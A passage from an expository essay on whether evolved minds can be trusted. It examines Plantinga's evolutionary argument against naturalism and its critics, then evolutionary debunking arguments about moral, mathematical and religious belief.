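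Arthur Balfour, a philosopher who later became British prime minister, gave an early version of this argument in *The Foundations of Belief* (1895). He argued that naturalism traces all our beliefs to causes that have nothing to do with reason, and so undermines the science it relies on. C. S. Lewis made a similar argument in *Miracles* (1947). The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied in 1948 that Lewis had confused irrational causes, such as prejudice, with causes that merely involve no reasoning, such as events in nerve cells. An argument's validity depends on its premises and conclusion, whatever happened in the brain of the person who thought of it. Lewis later rewrote the chapter. *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism* points out that Lewis opposed every kind of naturalism, while Plantinga opposes only naturalism combined with evolution. Plantinga also avoids Anscombe's objection, since he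 claims only that physical causes shaped by selection would be unlikely to produce mostly true beliefs.

### How likely are reliable faculties?

Plantinga imagines creatures much like us who evolved on another planet without any help from God, so that we don't assume what we already believe about ourselves. Their beliefs might have no effect on their behaviour, or might affect it but not because of their content. Or the content might affect behaviour, either harmfully or usefully. Plantinga sees little reason to expect mostly true beliefs unless their content is useful, and even then he thinks the case is weaker than it looks.

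Any useful action fits many combinations of belief and desire, and in many of them the belief is false. Paul, a hominid, might run from a tiger because he wants to pet it and thinks running away is the way to do so. He might instead think the tiger is an illusion and have resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it, to keep his weight down. Or he might think he is about to run a race and that the tiger is the starting signal.

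Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation "laughable" but offers rough estimates. He ignores the possibility that content is harmful, as very unlikely. Given naturalism and evolution, he puts the chance that content affects behaviour at 0.3, and the chance that it does not at 0.7. He puts the chance of reliable faculties at 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The overall probability is then

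(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41

Plantinga says other reasonable estimates would not change the result significantly. But he also calculates that if the content of our beliefs is as likely to affect behaviour as not, the probability that our faculties are reliable is 0.55, which is more likely than not. Someone who is 95% sure that content affects behaviour would get about 0.87. Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, makes a similar point about people who start from the common-sense view that we act as we do because of what we believe. The low figure therefore depends mostly on Plantinga's reasons for thinking that, if naturalism is true, content probably does not affect behaviour.

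### Could the same brain state have had a different content?

Suppose someone reads a poem so loudly that a glass breaks. The words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else. According to Neels, Plantinga borrows this illustration from Dretske. Most naturalists think a belief is a structure in the brain. Plantinga says it is easy to see how such a structure could move muscles through its connections and the rate at which its neurons fire. But it seems to him that the structure would have moved the same muscles even if its content had been different.

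Boudry and Vlerick reply that the content of a brain state depends on what the state does, so we cannot switch the content and leave everything else as it was. They compare a brain state to a key on a calculator. If someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys, the calculator still works as before, and anyone using it would soon notice that something was wrong. The key for 3 is still the key for 3, whatever its label, because of what it does in the calculator. Similarly, a state that never made anyone avoid snakes, even someone who badly wanted not to be bitten, could hardly be the belief that snakes are dangerous.

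Plantinga asks what the same brain structure would have done with a different content, but that combination may therefore be impossible. Boudry and Vlerick report his reply that we can also reason about impossible situations, as when we ask what would follow if 2 were greater than 3. He did not develop this reply, and it doesn't seem to help him much, because selection has only acted on possible brains. If different contents always go with different wiring in those brains, selection can favour some contents over others.

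Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution, and True Belief*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the brain completely fixes content. He imagines that a state has a certain content if it scores at least 30 points. It might get 20 points for causing a certain kind of behaviour and 15 for a feature unrelated to behaviour, and lose 12 for causing behaviour that fits a rival content. No single feature is essential, but selection for the right behaviour also tends to favour the content that goes with it.

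Law's main example is a thirsty man who walks five miles south, which suggests that he believes there is water there. If the only water he can reach is to the south, his belief is true and he survives, while a man who walks north has a false belief and dies. Law points out that this holds even if the content of a belief causes nothing. It would also hold if beliefs were states of an immaterial soul, as long as those states led to behaviour.

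The man drinks when he arrives, which would not make sense if he were walking south to get away from water he believed was in the north. To keep that interpretation, we would have to reinterpret the rest of his behaviour too, and at some point it is hard to see what would make it the right one.

Law admits that he has only suggested such ties between content and behaviour exist, and that Plantinga's argument might still succeed if they turned out to be unlikely given naturalism. However, the ties seem to come from what it is to believe something, so theists have as much reason to accept them as naturalists do. Their main limitation is that they are strongest for beliefs that lead directly to action, whereas a belief about the origin of the universe may never affect what anyone does.

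### A thousand beliefs

Plantinga also considers naturalists who hold that having a certain content is the same thing as having certain neural properties. On this view content does cause behaviour, but he argues that its truth makes no difference, because the neural properties produce the same useful behaviour whether the content is true or false. He concludes that we should put the chance that any given belief is true at about one half. He then supposes that a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs and that its faculties count as reliable only if at least three quarters of those beliefs are true.

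The chance of this is the same as the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. If C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k beliefs out of 1,000, it comes to

[C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] ÷ 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

Plantinga's figure, "less than 10⁻⁵⁸", is therefore correct, but a fairly small change in the chance that each belief is true would change it enormously.

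| Chance that each belief is true | Chance that at least 750 of 1,000 are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 70% | about 0.03% |
| 75% | just over 50% |
| 80% | more than 99.99% |

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Beliefs that come from the same eyes or the same memory tend to be right or wrong together, just as a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high is wrong every day. Suppose the creature has ten faculties that produce 100 beliefs each, and each faculty has an even chance of being always right or always wrong. At least eight of the ten must then be right, and the chance of this is 56 ÷ 1,024, or about 5.5%. If all 1,000 beliefs were either true together or false together, the chance would be one half. Treating every belief as a separate coin toss ignores the faculties, whose reliability is what the argument is supposed to assess.

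Plantinga's reason for choosing one half is also doubtful. Boudry and Vlerick give the example of an early hominid who believes that a certain mushroom is not poisonous, and so eats it. If he is right he gets a meal, and if he is wrong he may die. The belief causes the same behaviour in both cases, but the behaviour is useful only if the belief is true.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, explain the mistake with a barometer. If we already know that a storm is approaching, a low reading doesn't help us predict rain, even though low readings and rain are correlated. Similarly, once we know that a set of beliefs produces useful behaviour, knowing whether those beliefs are true may not help us predict whether they will evolve. But true beliefs could still be much more likely than false ones to produce useful behaviour.

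Plantinga mentions dreams as a case where a belief's neural properties could be useful even though its content is false. This is possible, but people do not usually find food or avoid tigers by acting on their dreams, so the same may not hold for beliefs that guide action.

### Can nearly all of a creature's beliefs be false but useful?

Paul's mistake about the tiger saves him once, but false beliefs also combine. *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology* (Lemos, 2003) quotes an example by the philosopher Evan Fales, in which a caveman called Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he thinks is light and soft. When he comes across a puff adder, he drops the rock on it because he also thinks that light, soft things kill adders. Next he meets an angry warthog. He believes that dancing on something light will drive warthogs away, so he climbs onto the rock and dances. False beliefs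 that cancel each other out in one situation are likely to cause disaster in the next.

According to Lemos, Plantinga replied by making the mistake systematic. He imagines a tribe who believe that God created everything and who can think of things only as created. One of their thoughts might be "The tiger creature approaching me is dangerous". On Bertrand Russell's theory of such phrases, this means that exactly one tiger creature is approaching and that it is dangerous. If there is no God, there are no created things, so this thought is false, and so are all the tribe's other thoughts. Yet they run from tigers and pick apples as successfully as anyone else. Plantinga makes the same point with a tribe who think that every plant and animal is a witch.

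Lemos answers that early humans probably thought things like "That's dangerous" or "This is food", which imply nothing about who made what. Fitelson and Sober add that selection acts only on variants that occur, and that nobody has shown that our ancestors included people who thought of trees as witches. Nunley (2005), in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, reports Plantinga's reply. Plantinga assumes only that faculties producing mostly false beliefs were not much less likely to arise than ones producing mostly true beliefs, not that every conceivable variant occurred. If nobody can estimate how likely such faculties were to arise, he says, the probability that our faculties are reliable is inscrutable, which is enough for his argument.

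The tribe's beliefs fail in an odd way, however. "The tiger creature approaching me is dangerous" implies that something dangerous is approaching, which is true. The tribe lack this true belief only because they cannot drop the idea of a creature from any of their thoughts. People who could recombine the parts of their thoughts, as Evans thought conceptual thinkers must be able to, would soon have many true beliefs. Even without such beliefs, the tribe can tell tigers from trees and dangerous things from safe ones.

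So even if someone in the tribe learned that most of their beliefs were strictly false, they would not have to give up all their beliefs. Fitelson and Sober similarly argue that a reason to doubt that at least 90% of our beliefs are true is not automatically a reason to doubt that at least half are, or that a fair number are. To reach his conclusion, Plantinga has to undermine these weaker claims too.

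Plantinga also points out that fleeing predators and finding food "do not require true belief, or even belief at all". Boudry and Vlerick meant their comparison of beliefs to wings to answer this argument.

### What kind of probability is this?

In 1993 Plantinga also used the reliability of our faculties as evidence against naturalism. Fitelson and Sober found that his assumptions for this "preliminary argument" were inconsistent. He took it as nearly certain that our faculties are reliable, and he treated theism and evolutionary naturalism as the only serious possibilities, with comparable probabilities. If each has a probability of 0.5, and our faculties are certain to be reliable given theism but have only a 0.2 chance of being reliable given naturalism, then the overall probability that they are reliable is 0.6, which is far from certain. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga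 accepted that the preliminary argument contained an error but said this did not affect his main argument.

Neels finds a difficulty in the main argument too. Plantinga says he has in mind objective probabilities, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. The probability of reliable faculties given naturalism and evolution is

P(reliable faculties and naturalism and evolution) ÷ P(naturalism and evolution)

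Many theists, including Plantinga, believe that God exists necessarily. If so, the objective probability of naturalism is zero, and calculating the probability of anything given naturalism would require dividing by zero. A theist who uses the argument must therefore mean something else by probability, such as how confident it is reasonable to be.

But reasonable people may differ about how likely content is to affect behaviour. Plantinga has sometimes tried to settle this with the principle of indifference, on which possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle notoriously gives conflicting answers. Suppose a factory makes squares with sides of up to 2 metres. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a square's sides are shorter than 1 metre is a half. If all areas up to 4 square metres are equally likely, the chance is only a quarter.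 If we know nothing else about the factory, we have no reason to start from lengths rather than areas.

These problems count against any specific low estimate of the probability, including one that gives each belief a one-half chance of being true. They do not show that the probability is high, and Plantinga can still say that nobody knows what it is.

### When does a probability give us a reason for doubt?

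Nunley, who defends Plantinga, accepts that a low probability is not always a defeater. The chance of drawing an ace on the first try is only one in 13, but someone who remembers doing it last night has no reason to doubt it. Fitelson and Sober argue that naturalists may likewise have other evidence that their faculties are reliable, even if evolution was unlikely to make them so. A good theory can also give a low probability to a long list of facts taken together. If it gives each of 100 independent facts a probability of 99%, the probability that all of them are true is only 37%.

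Plantinga thinks our situation is more like that of someone who buys a thermometer and then learns that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of the instruments badly. The buyer can't say how likely this one is to work. If it reads 30 degrees and they have no other way to check the temperature, they should not believe the reading. His other example is an explorer on a distant planet who finds something like a radio. It produces English sentences about matters the explorer knows nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. The explorer doesn't know who made the device or why, so they have no good reason to believe the sentences.

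Paul Draper, in a debate with Plantinga published by Internet Infidels, agrees that the probability of reliable faculties is inscrutable but denies that naturalists must therefore stop trusting them. An unknown probability often does seem harmless. Fitelson and Sober observe that few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, yet this is no reason to doubt special relativity. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Plantinga (2000) replies to examples like this that only relevant facts count, and that how our minds came about is relevant to whether they are reliable, while the population of China is not.

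But other facts about a thing are relevant besides its origin. If the buyer compares the new thermometer with several others for a month and they always give the same reading, the factory owner's opinions hardly matter. Plantinga's buyer and explorer have to rely on what they know about origins because he gives them no other information. Fitelson and Sober complain that he assumes, without argument, that naturalists also have no other information about their faculties.

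Plantinga extends the argument to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, as many people read him, and to anyone else who has no view about where our minds came from. He says that if they think about the question and can't estimate how likely their faculties are to be reliable, they too should stop trusting those faculties, although human nature may not let them. This makes the argument much less about evolution. It also makes it harder to accept, because an agnostic who wondered about the origin of human eyesight would apparently have to settle that question before believing there was a cup on the table.

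Some philosophers think that no argument of this kind could work. Wittgenstein compared certain basic convictions to the hinges on which a door turns. *The evolutionary argument against naturalism* (2022), drawing on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, holds that trust in our faculties is a "hinge commitment", which we cannot assess rationally because all assessment depends on it. However, Plantinga describes a person who comes to believe that alien scientists have captured them and are feeding them mostly false beliefs. That person does seem to have a reason to doubt their faculties. If so, we can have reason to doubt even a hinge commitment, and we still need to know whether evolution gives us a similar reason.

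The doubt also applies to the argument that produced it. If naturalists should distrust all their beliefs, they should also distrust their belief that the probability is low or inscrutable. Plantinga accepts this and calls the doubt a "self-defeating defeater". But he denies that this lets naturalists trust their minds again, because a reason to doubt every belief is also a reason to doubt that one's faculties are reliable. The naturalist would keep alternating between doubting their beliefs and doubting the reason for that doubt.

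### Can we use our faculties to defend them?

Plantinga argues that a naturalist can't settle the matter by testing people's eyesight, memory and reasoning. In his example, a naturalist who goes to a "cognitive-reliability laboratory" at MIT for a check-up has to rely on her own faculties to believe that the laboratory exists and that its scientists have given her a good report. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said it would be equally ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

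William Alston called arguments like this epistemically circular. An argument that a source of belief is reliable is epistemically circular if we must rely on that source to accept the premises. Unlike an ordinary circular argument, it need not have its conclusion among its premises. For example, someone might argue that perception is reliable because it has often been right, but rely on perception to find out when it was right. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. But it cannot help someone who already has a reason to doubt perception.

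Even people with no such doubt should be suspicious of some of these arguments. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge but has never checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is very reliable. This reasoning, called bootstrapping, is worthless because she would reach the same conclusion if the needle were stuck. Vogel used the case against reliabilism. If the gauge is reliable, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank comes from a reliable process, and it is hard for a reliabilist to say where she went wrong.

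Her test would be useful if the gauge could fail it. She could put a stick in the tank, or see whether the car stops when the needle reaches "empty". We test our senses in the same way. A straight stick partly in water looks bent but feels straight, so at least one of the two senses is wrong. All these tests rely on our faculties, but their results aren't fixed in advance, and some reveal errors.

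Boudry and Vlerick think science developed through checks of this kind, a process they approvingly call "bootstrapping". They accuse Plantinga of a "foundationalist fallacy", the assumption that if our natural faculties are a little shaky, everything we build on them must collapse. Scientists pool their work over generations, use instruments and mathematics, and compare predictions with what happens. They often reach conclusions far from what intuition would suggest. Evolutionary theory, for instance, goes against a natural tendency to think that each species has a fixed essence.

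Checking many observations against each other can correct individual errors. If 101 independent observations each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 50% chance, the majority will be right only half the time, however many observations there are. So Boudry and Vlerick's reply works if our unaided faculties are at least somewhat better than chance and their errors are not all of the same kind. It doesn't help if, as Plantinga suggests, each belief is as likely to be false as true. He also points out that science is itself an extension of our ordinary ways of learning about the world.

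According to Neels, Plantinga agrees that people may trust their faculties until they have good reason not to. He thinks that naturalism and evolution supply that reason. If he is right, checking our faculties cannot help, because every check uses a faculty already in doubt. If he is wrong, we can use our faculties without first proving them reliable, and it counts in their favour that our senses and reasoning often agree, correct each other and predict new events.

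Fitelson and Sober use one of Plantinga's own principles against him. He proposed that one belief cannot defeat another if the person rationally thinks the first gets its support from the second. Naturalists believe in evolution because of observations and reasoning, so their belief depends on trusting their faculties. By this principle, that belief cannot be a reason to stop trusting those faculties. But the principle looks too strong, because a woman can learn that her eyesight is poor by reading an optician's letter with her own eyes. She should not, however, treat the letter as certain while doubting everything else she sees.

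### Is theism any better off?

Descartes tried to show that we can trust our minds because God made them and is not a deceiver. Critics have objected ever since that he had to trust his mind to prove that God exists. Fitelson and Sober conclude that theists and naturalists are equally unable to answer someone who doubts everything and demands that we justify all our methods from the ground up.

Plantinga can accept this, since he claims only that theists lack the naturalist's reason to doubt their faculties, not that they can prove those faculties reliable. Christians, Jews and perhaps Muslims believe that God made human beings in his image and gave them the ability to know things. Plantinga thinks that, given this belief, we should expect our faculties to be reliable.

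In an abstract that appears in Secular Frontier's *But Theists Do It Too*, Jimmy Licon objects that theists believe much of God's thinking is unknown to us, so God might have a good reason, which we cannot guess, for leaving us with unreliable minds. If theists can't rule this out, they too must say that the probability that our faculties are reliable is inscrutable. A theist could answer that God has revealed that he wants people to know him and the world he made. But they would need to trust their minds to recognise a revelation and understand it correctly.

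The belief that God exists also does not by itself make reliable faculties likely. That takes the further belief that God wants us to have mostly true beliefs. If theists may include this further belief because they already hold it, naturalists can ask why they may not include their own, such as Law's view that content is tied to behaviour. Plantinga could reply, correctly, that the image of God is a central doctrine of his religion and was not added to rescue it, but the tie between belief and action was hardly invented for this debate either.

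The systematic errors that psychologists have found in human reasoning, for example in judging probabilities, create a further difficulty. Fitelson and Sober think evolution would lead us to expect minds that are good at practical matters affecting survival and less good at philosophy and theoretical science. They are not sure that traditional theism predicts the same mixture. Theists can suggest reasons why God would allow this mixture, but the more such reasons they accept, the harder it is to dismiss Licon's suggestion.

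Stacey and McNabb (2025), in *Sola Scriptura and the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, apply the pattern of Plantinga's argument to disagreements among Christians. Many Protestants hold that scripture is the only infallible authority on doctrine, and that the Catholic and Eastern churches have fallen into error. The paper argues that if this is so, it is improbable that any Protestant can reliably form true beliefs about controversial doctrines. Those doctrines include the one about scripture, so the Protestant position would undermine itself. A Protestant could reply that the other churches went wrong for particular reasons that Protestants can avoid, such as giving too much weight to tradition. Still, believing that God made our minds to know the truth evidently does not settle how far to trust them about God, and nobody can check their beliefs about God by going to look.

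## On which subjects should an evolutionary origin weaken our beliefs?

Plantinga's argument, if it worked, would give naturalists a reason to doubt everything they believe. Most philosophers who raise doubts about evolved minds have a narrower target. They accept that people can see tigers and count apples, but suspect that on a subject such as morality or religion, people would believe much the same things whatever the truth was. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, take its general form from the philosopher Guy Kahane:

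1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process is "off-track", meaning that it produces beliefs without regard to whether they are true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

A debunking argument removes one source of support for a belief without showing that the belief is false, so a belief with other support can survive it. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* gives the example of someone who describes a new species of bird and then turns out to be a pathological liar. His listeners have lost their reason to believe in the bird, but they have not gained evidence that there is no such bird. They would have that evidence if they washed the only specimen and found a dyed pigeon.

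### The Milvian bridge

In 312 Constantine defeated his rival Maxentius at the Milvian Bridge. According to tradition, he won because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false. Wilkins and Griffiths use "Milvian bridge" to mean an account that similarly links true belief to evolutionary success. A subject has such a bridge if our ancestors' beliefs about it helped them succeed because those beliefs were true, or close enough to true that we can reasonably trust our evolved faculties on that subject.

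Wilkins and Griffiths think sceptics confuse a means with an end when they object, as they often do, that selection favours fitness, not truth. Some frogs signal to one another by holding up a back leg and waving the foot. The signal is silent, and other frogs can notice it even in a noisy place. Biologists can sensibly ask whether selection favoured leg-waving for being silent or for working despite noise. It was probably for working despite noise, because leg-waving evolved several times in frogs that live along loud, fast streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured leg-waving for working despite noise *or* for increasing fitness, since it increased fitness by working despite noise. Similarly, an animal may leave more offspring because it is better at finding out where the food is.

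Wilkins and Griffiths also argue that tracking truth must be the basic function of cognition. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so it must do something useful, and they find it hard to see what that could be other than tracking truth. Churchland had already suggested an alternative function, getting the body parts where they should be. Wilkins and Griffiths could reply that an animal can't do this well without registering where things are. That reply is convincing for beliefs about rivers and tigers, but other mental states could still help an animal by moving it to act without describing anything.

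Their standard for tracking truth well is also fairly lenient. An animal meets it by getting as much relevant truth as its resources allow, while accepting no more error than it must to get that truth. A predator detector could meet this standard even if four in five of its alarms were false. A Milvian bridge therefore doesn't guarantee that most beliefs on a subject are true.

### Tables and cliffs

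The link between true belief and survival is most direct for everyday objects. Someone who believed that the ground continued past the edge of a cliff was likely to die because the belief was false. Physics complicates this a little. The physicist Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1928 that his writing table, which seemed solid, was mostly empty space. Wilkins and Griffiths see no need to give up the ordinary belief. Human categories are only one way to classify things, and some animals see ultraviolet colours that we miss, but our categories would not be useful if nothing in the world corresponded to them. The models in which perception serves many tasks support a similar conclusion, that selection preserves an animal's ability to perceive the differences that matter to it.

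Some metaphysicians go further and deny that there are tables at all, only particles that we group into tables because it is useful. Bagwell, in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that evolutionary biology itself depends on our beliefs about objects. If we had to give up those beliefs, we would lose the scientific support for the claim that evolution explains them. He argues that restating the theory of evolution without mentioning objects isn't enough to avoid this problem.

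### How did minds built for local problems reach distant truths?

Having true beliefs about quarks did not help our ancestors reproduce. For science, Wilkins and Griffiths propose an indirect bridge between evolutionary success and true belief. Scientists defend their conclusions and methods with data and arguments, which other people can examine with the faculties they use for everyday matters. If those faculties are trustworthy, people can also use them to find where the faculties themselves go wrong, as they do when they measure the lines in a visual illusion.

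But people often reason badly. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau describes a cancer that 1% of people have and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of people without it. Few people can work out the chance that someone who tests positive has the cancer. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have it and test positive, and 99 of the other 990 also test positive, so the chance is 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%. We then need to explain how a species that finds this hard sent people to the moon.

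Papineau answers that people can look for methods that give true answers and then make themselves use them. This takes two abilities, neither of which had to evolve for the sake of science. One is understanding other minds. In a standard example, Sally puts her sweets in a basket and leaves the room, and her mother moves them to a drawer. A child who can say that Sally will look in the basket knows that beliefs can be false, and can want to avoid making the same mistake. The other is means-end thinking, which is working out how to reach a goal. Someone who wants to be right about where the tiger is can work out that looking for tracks is better than guessing.

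Papineau calls the result theoretical rationality, the ability to form accurate beliefs about a wide range of topics. He thinks it began as a by-product of the other two abilities. Early astronomers kept records so they would not have to rely on memory. Courts developed procedures to prevent false verdicts, and merchants used double-entry bookkeeping to catch mistakes. Schools then taught such methods to people who did not need to know why they worked. The quick, inborn ways of judging remain, so someone who has calculated the 9% may still feel that a positive test means cancer, just as the lines in the illusion still look unequal after we measure them.

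Being able to think about truth is different from wanting it. Papineau suggests that selection may later have favoured a desire for truth for its own sake. Our ancestors benefited from wanting food and sex without thinking about descendants, and people who wanted to be right would have benefited without understanding why. He points out that people investigate the origin of the universe with no practical aim, but admits that culture might explain this. His proposal is speculative, but the by-product explanation doesn't depend on it.

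Papineau also suggests that evolution gave us a quick mechanism for spotting reliable sources, which produces our judgments about who "knows" something. Like other quick mechanisms, it would sometimes be wrong, and he thinks its mistakes may include the intuitions that philosophers use against reliabilism, such as the feeling that Truetemp does not know the temperature. To make this debunking argument convincing, he would need evidence for the mechanism that does not depend on the intuitions he wants to explain away.

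### Street's dilemma

Moral realists think some things are right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels about them, even after reflection. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against this view and realism about every other kind of value. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. In nearly every culture, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, and said the unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

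Street thinks selection shaped simple tendencies, which we partly share with chimpanzees, to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. Those tendencies then influenced the judgments people make in words, so her account does not assume genes for moral opinions. She admits the details are speculative, but a realist who accepts the outline has to say how this history relates to the moral truth.

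If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, it has pushed them around as wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. A realist may reply that people can steer by thinking carefully about their values. Street answers that we can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, which the same forces also influenced.

The realist can say instead that our ancestors did well because they grasped moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is the adaptive link account, on which moral judgments were useful because they led people to respond to their circumstances in ways that helped them leave more descendants. The table compares the two.

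| Common judgment | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Parents should care for their children | This is true, and it was useful to recognise it | People who thought so cared for their children, more of whom survived |
| Outsiders deserve less than members of one's own group | No good explanation, if the judgment is false | People who thought so mostly helped relatives and those likely to return the help |

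The adaptive link account also needs fewer assumptions, because it does not refer to moral truths. But any explanation of why it was useful to believe that a predator was near has to refer to the predator. In Wilkins and Griffiths's terms, there is a bridge for beliefs about predators but none for beliefs about moral facts that are independent of us.

Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things, not that nothing matters. On one such view, a person's reasons depend on which of their judgments would survive scrutiny in light of the others. People can still be wrong about particular matters, but evolution cannot have led them away from truths about value that are independent of what they value, because there are none. Clarke-Doane objects that debunking does not usually work this way. When we learn that the person who told us about a bird was a liar, we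 doubt that the bird exists rather than conclude that facts about birds depend on our opinions. Street can reply that she is offering a choice between giving up realism and accepting that most of our values are mistaken. Hardly anyone is willing to accept that, so she thinks it is more reasonable to give up realism.

### The realist's reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, tries to explain why our beliefs would match independent moral truths even if neither caused the other, just as two clocks can show the same time because one person set them both. Selection led people to approve of things that help them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, then people came to approve of things that really are good, at least to some extent. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony.

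Enoch's reply starts from the moral belief that survival is good, which is the sort of belief Street says evolution would have given us whether or not it was true. His defenders can point out that we also rely on perception to explain why perception is reliable, but perception can fail the tests we give it. Darwin's hive people could give Enoch's argument with "the good of the hive" in place of "survival", and it would reassure them just as much about killing their brothers. A realist can insist that they would be wrong and we are right, but the argument does not help anyone find out who is right.

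Other realists answer differently. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. That account looks more promising if moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what allows people to live together, because noticing those could well have been useful. However, Street asks how we could know which natural facts are the moral ones without relying on the judgments in doubt.

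*The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents the debunker with a dilemma. If evolution gives us no grounds for doubting our moral beliefs, there is no problem to solve, and if it does, we can use those grounds to correct our mistakes. We need some idea of what the moral truth is to say that evolution has led us away from it. Someone who thinks that a stranger's pain matters as much as a cousin's can see the evolved preference for relatives as a bias and correct for it. This seems to be the most useful kind of debunking in ethics, because it gives people a reason to re-examine a particular judgment without giving up all the others.

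### What if one and one were not two?

Many debunkers assume that arithmetic is safe from their arguments. Suppose one lion is to the left of a bush and another is to the right. A person behind the bush who thinks that 1 + 1 = 2 will stay hidden, while someone who thinks that 1 + 1 = 0 may walk out. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that we can't explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 was useful without assuming that it is true.

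Clarke-Doane replies that the explanation needs only a fact about lions. If there is a lion on the left and no other lion there, and the same is true on the right, then there is a lion, and another lion, and no more. This is a truth of logic that doesn't mention numbers, whereas "1 + 1 = 2" is about the numbers 1 and 2, which had no effect on anyone's survival. Critics answer that a fact about lions can't explain why the belief is also useful with cliffs, apples and everything else. To cover every case, we may need a more powerful logic, and some philosophers find our knowledge of that logic as puzzling as our knowledge of arithmetic. Clarke-Doane had concluded in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that evolution challenges realism about mathematics as much as realism about morality.

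Debunkers often say that we would have had the same moral beliefs even if the moral truths had been different. The philosopher Michael Ruse imagines two worlds that are alike except that only one has an objective morality, and says that people in both would think and act the same. We can apply this test to a belief about a fly, because there might have been no fly. But mathematical truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, could not have been different, and most philosophers think the same of basic moral truths. On the standard way of understanding "if" sentences, we learn nothing by asking what we would have believed if such truths had been different. If we try to imagine the impossible anyway, we get odd results. If atoms arranged like a chair had not made up a chair, we would presumably still have believed in chairs, but this hardly seems a reason to stop believing in them.

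We could instead ask whether we might easily have been wrong, like the driver who looks at the one real barn among painted fronts. If the basic truths of a subject could not have been different, we could easily have been wrong about them only if we could easily have believed something else. If selection was bound to give us our basic moral beliefs, we could not easily have had others. So a debunker who makes evolution's influence seem inevitable also makes those beliefs, if true, look more secure. Clarke-Doane does not claim that our moral beliefs were inevitable. Darwin's example of the bees suggests that they were not, though we would have needed a very different history to live like bees.

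Clarke-Doane tentatively suggests that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they pass both tests. A possible counterexample is a man who believes a difficult theorem because a machine printed it, then learns that the machine's builder, who knew no mathematics, built it to print only that sentence. If the theorem is true, it could not have been false, and the machine could not easily have printed anything else. Yet the man should surely stop relying on the machine. A defender of Clarke-Doane's suggestion could reply that the builder might easily have chosen a false sentence. But if the builder would always have chosen the same sentence, that reply fails, and the printout still seems to give no reason to believe the theorem.

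Mathematics also has another kind of support, because scientists use it in theories that make successful predictions. Clarke-Doane accepts that this could arguably justify mathematical beliefs, but he thinks we would still have no explanation of why those beliefs match the facts about numbers.

### Did true religious beliefs help anyone survive?

One evolutionary explanation of religion is that people who believed in watchful gods cooperated better. Another is that religion is a by-product of our ancestors' need to notice when someone was behind an event. A mind that errs towards seeing agents may find one behind a storm, much as a bird may mistake a harmless passer-by for a hawk. Wilkins and Griffiths point out that neither explanation depends on whether the gods exist, so there is no Milvian bridge from the evolutionary success of these beliefs to their truth. One such explanation of Constantine's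 victory is that his Christian battle standard united a mostly Christian army.

In *Did natural selection select for true religious beliefs?* (2020), Van Eyghen and Bennett take opposite sides. Van Eyghen, drawing on Alston, compares religious beliefs to a map of a spiritual environment. He argues that if there is a God, people with roughly true beliefs about God will interact with him more successfully. They will become less self-centred and more loving, so they will flourish, and people who flourish tend to live longer and raise more children. Van Eyghen adds that the usual explanations of religious belief may explain why people believe in gods who punish, but not why they believe in a God who guides their lives.

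Bennett replies that the physical world determines who reproduces. A person who does not see a lion may die at once, but a person who worships the wrong god can still raise a large family. To find out whether true religious beliefs help people flourish, we would have to know which ones are true. Buddhists, Hindus and Christians all flourish, although their beliefs contradict one another. This is a strong objection to using flourishing as evidence for a religion, but it does not refute the claim that a God, if there is one, might help those who understand him. However, that claim reassures only people who already believe in such a God, just as Enoch's harmony reassures only those who already believe that survival is good.

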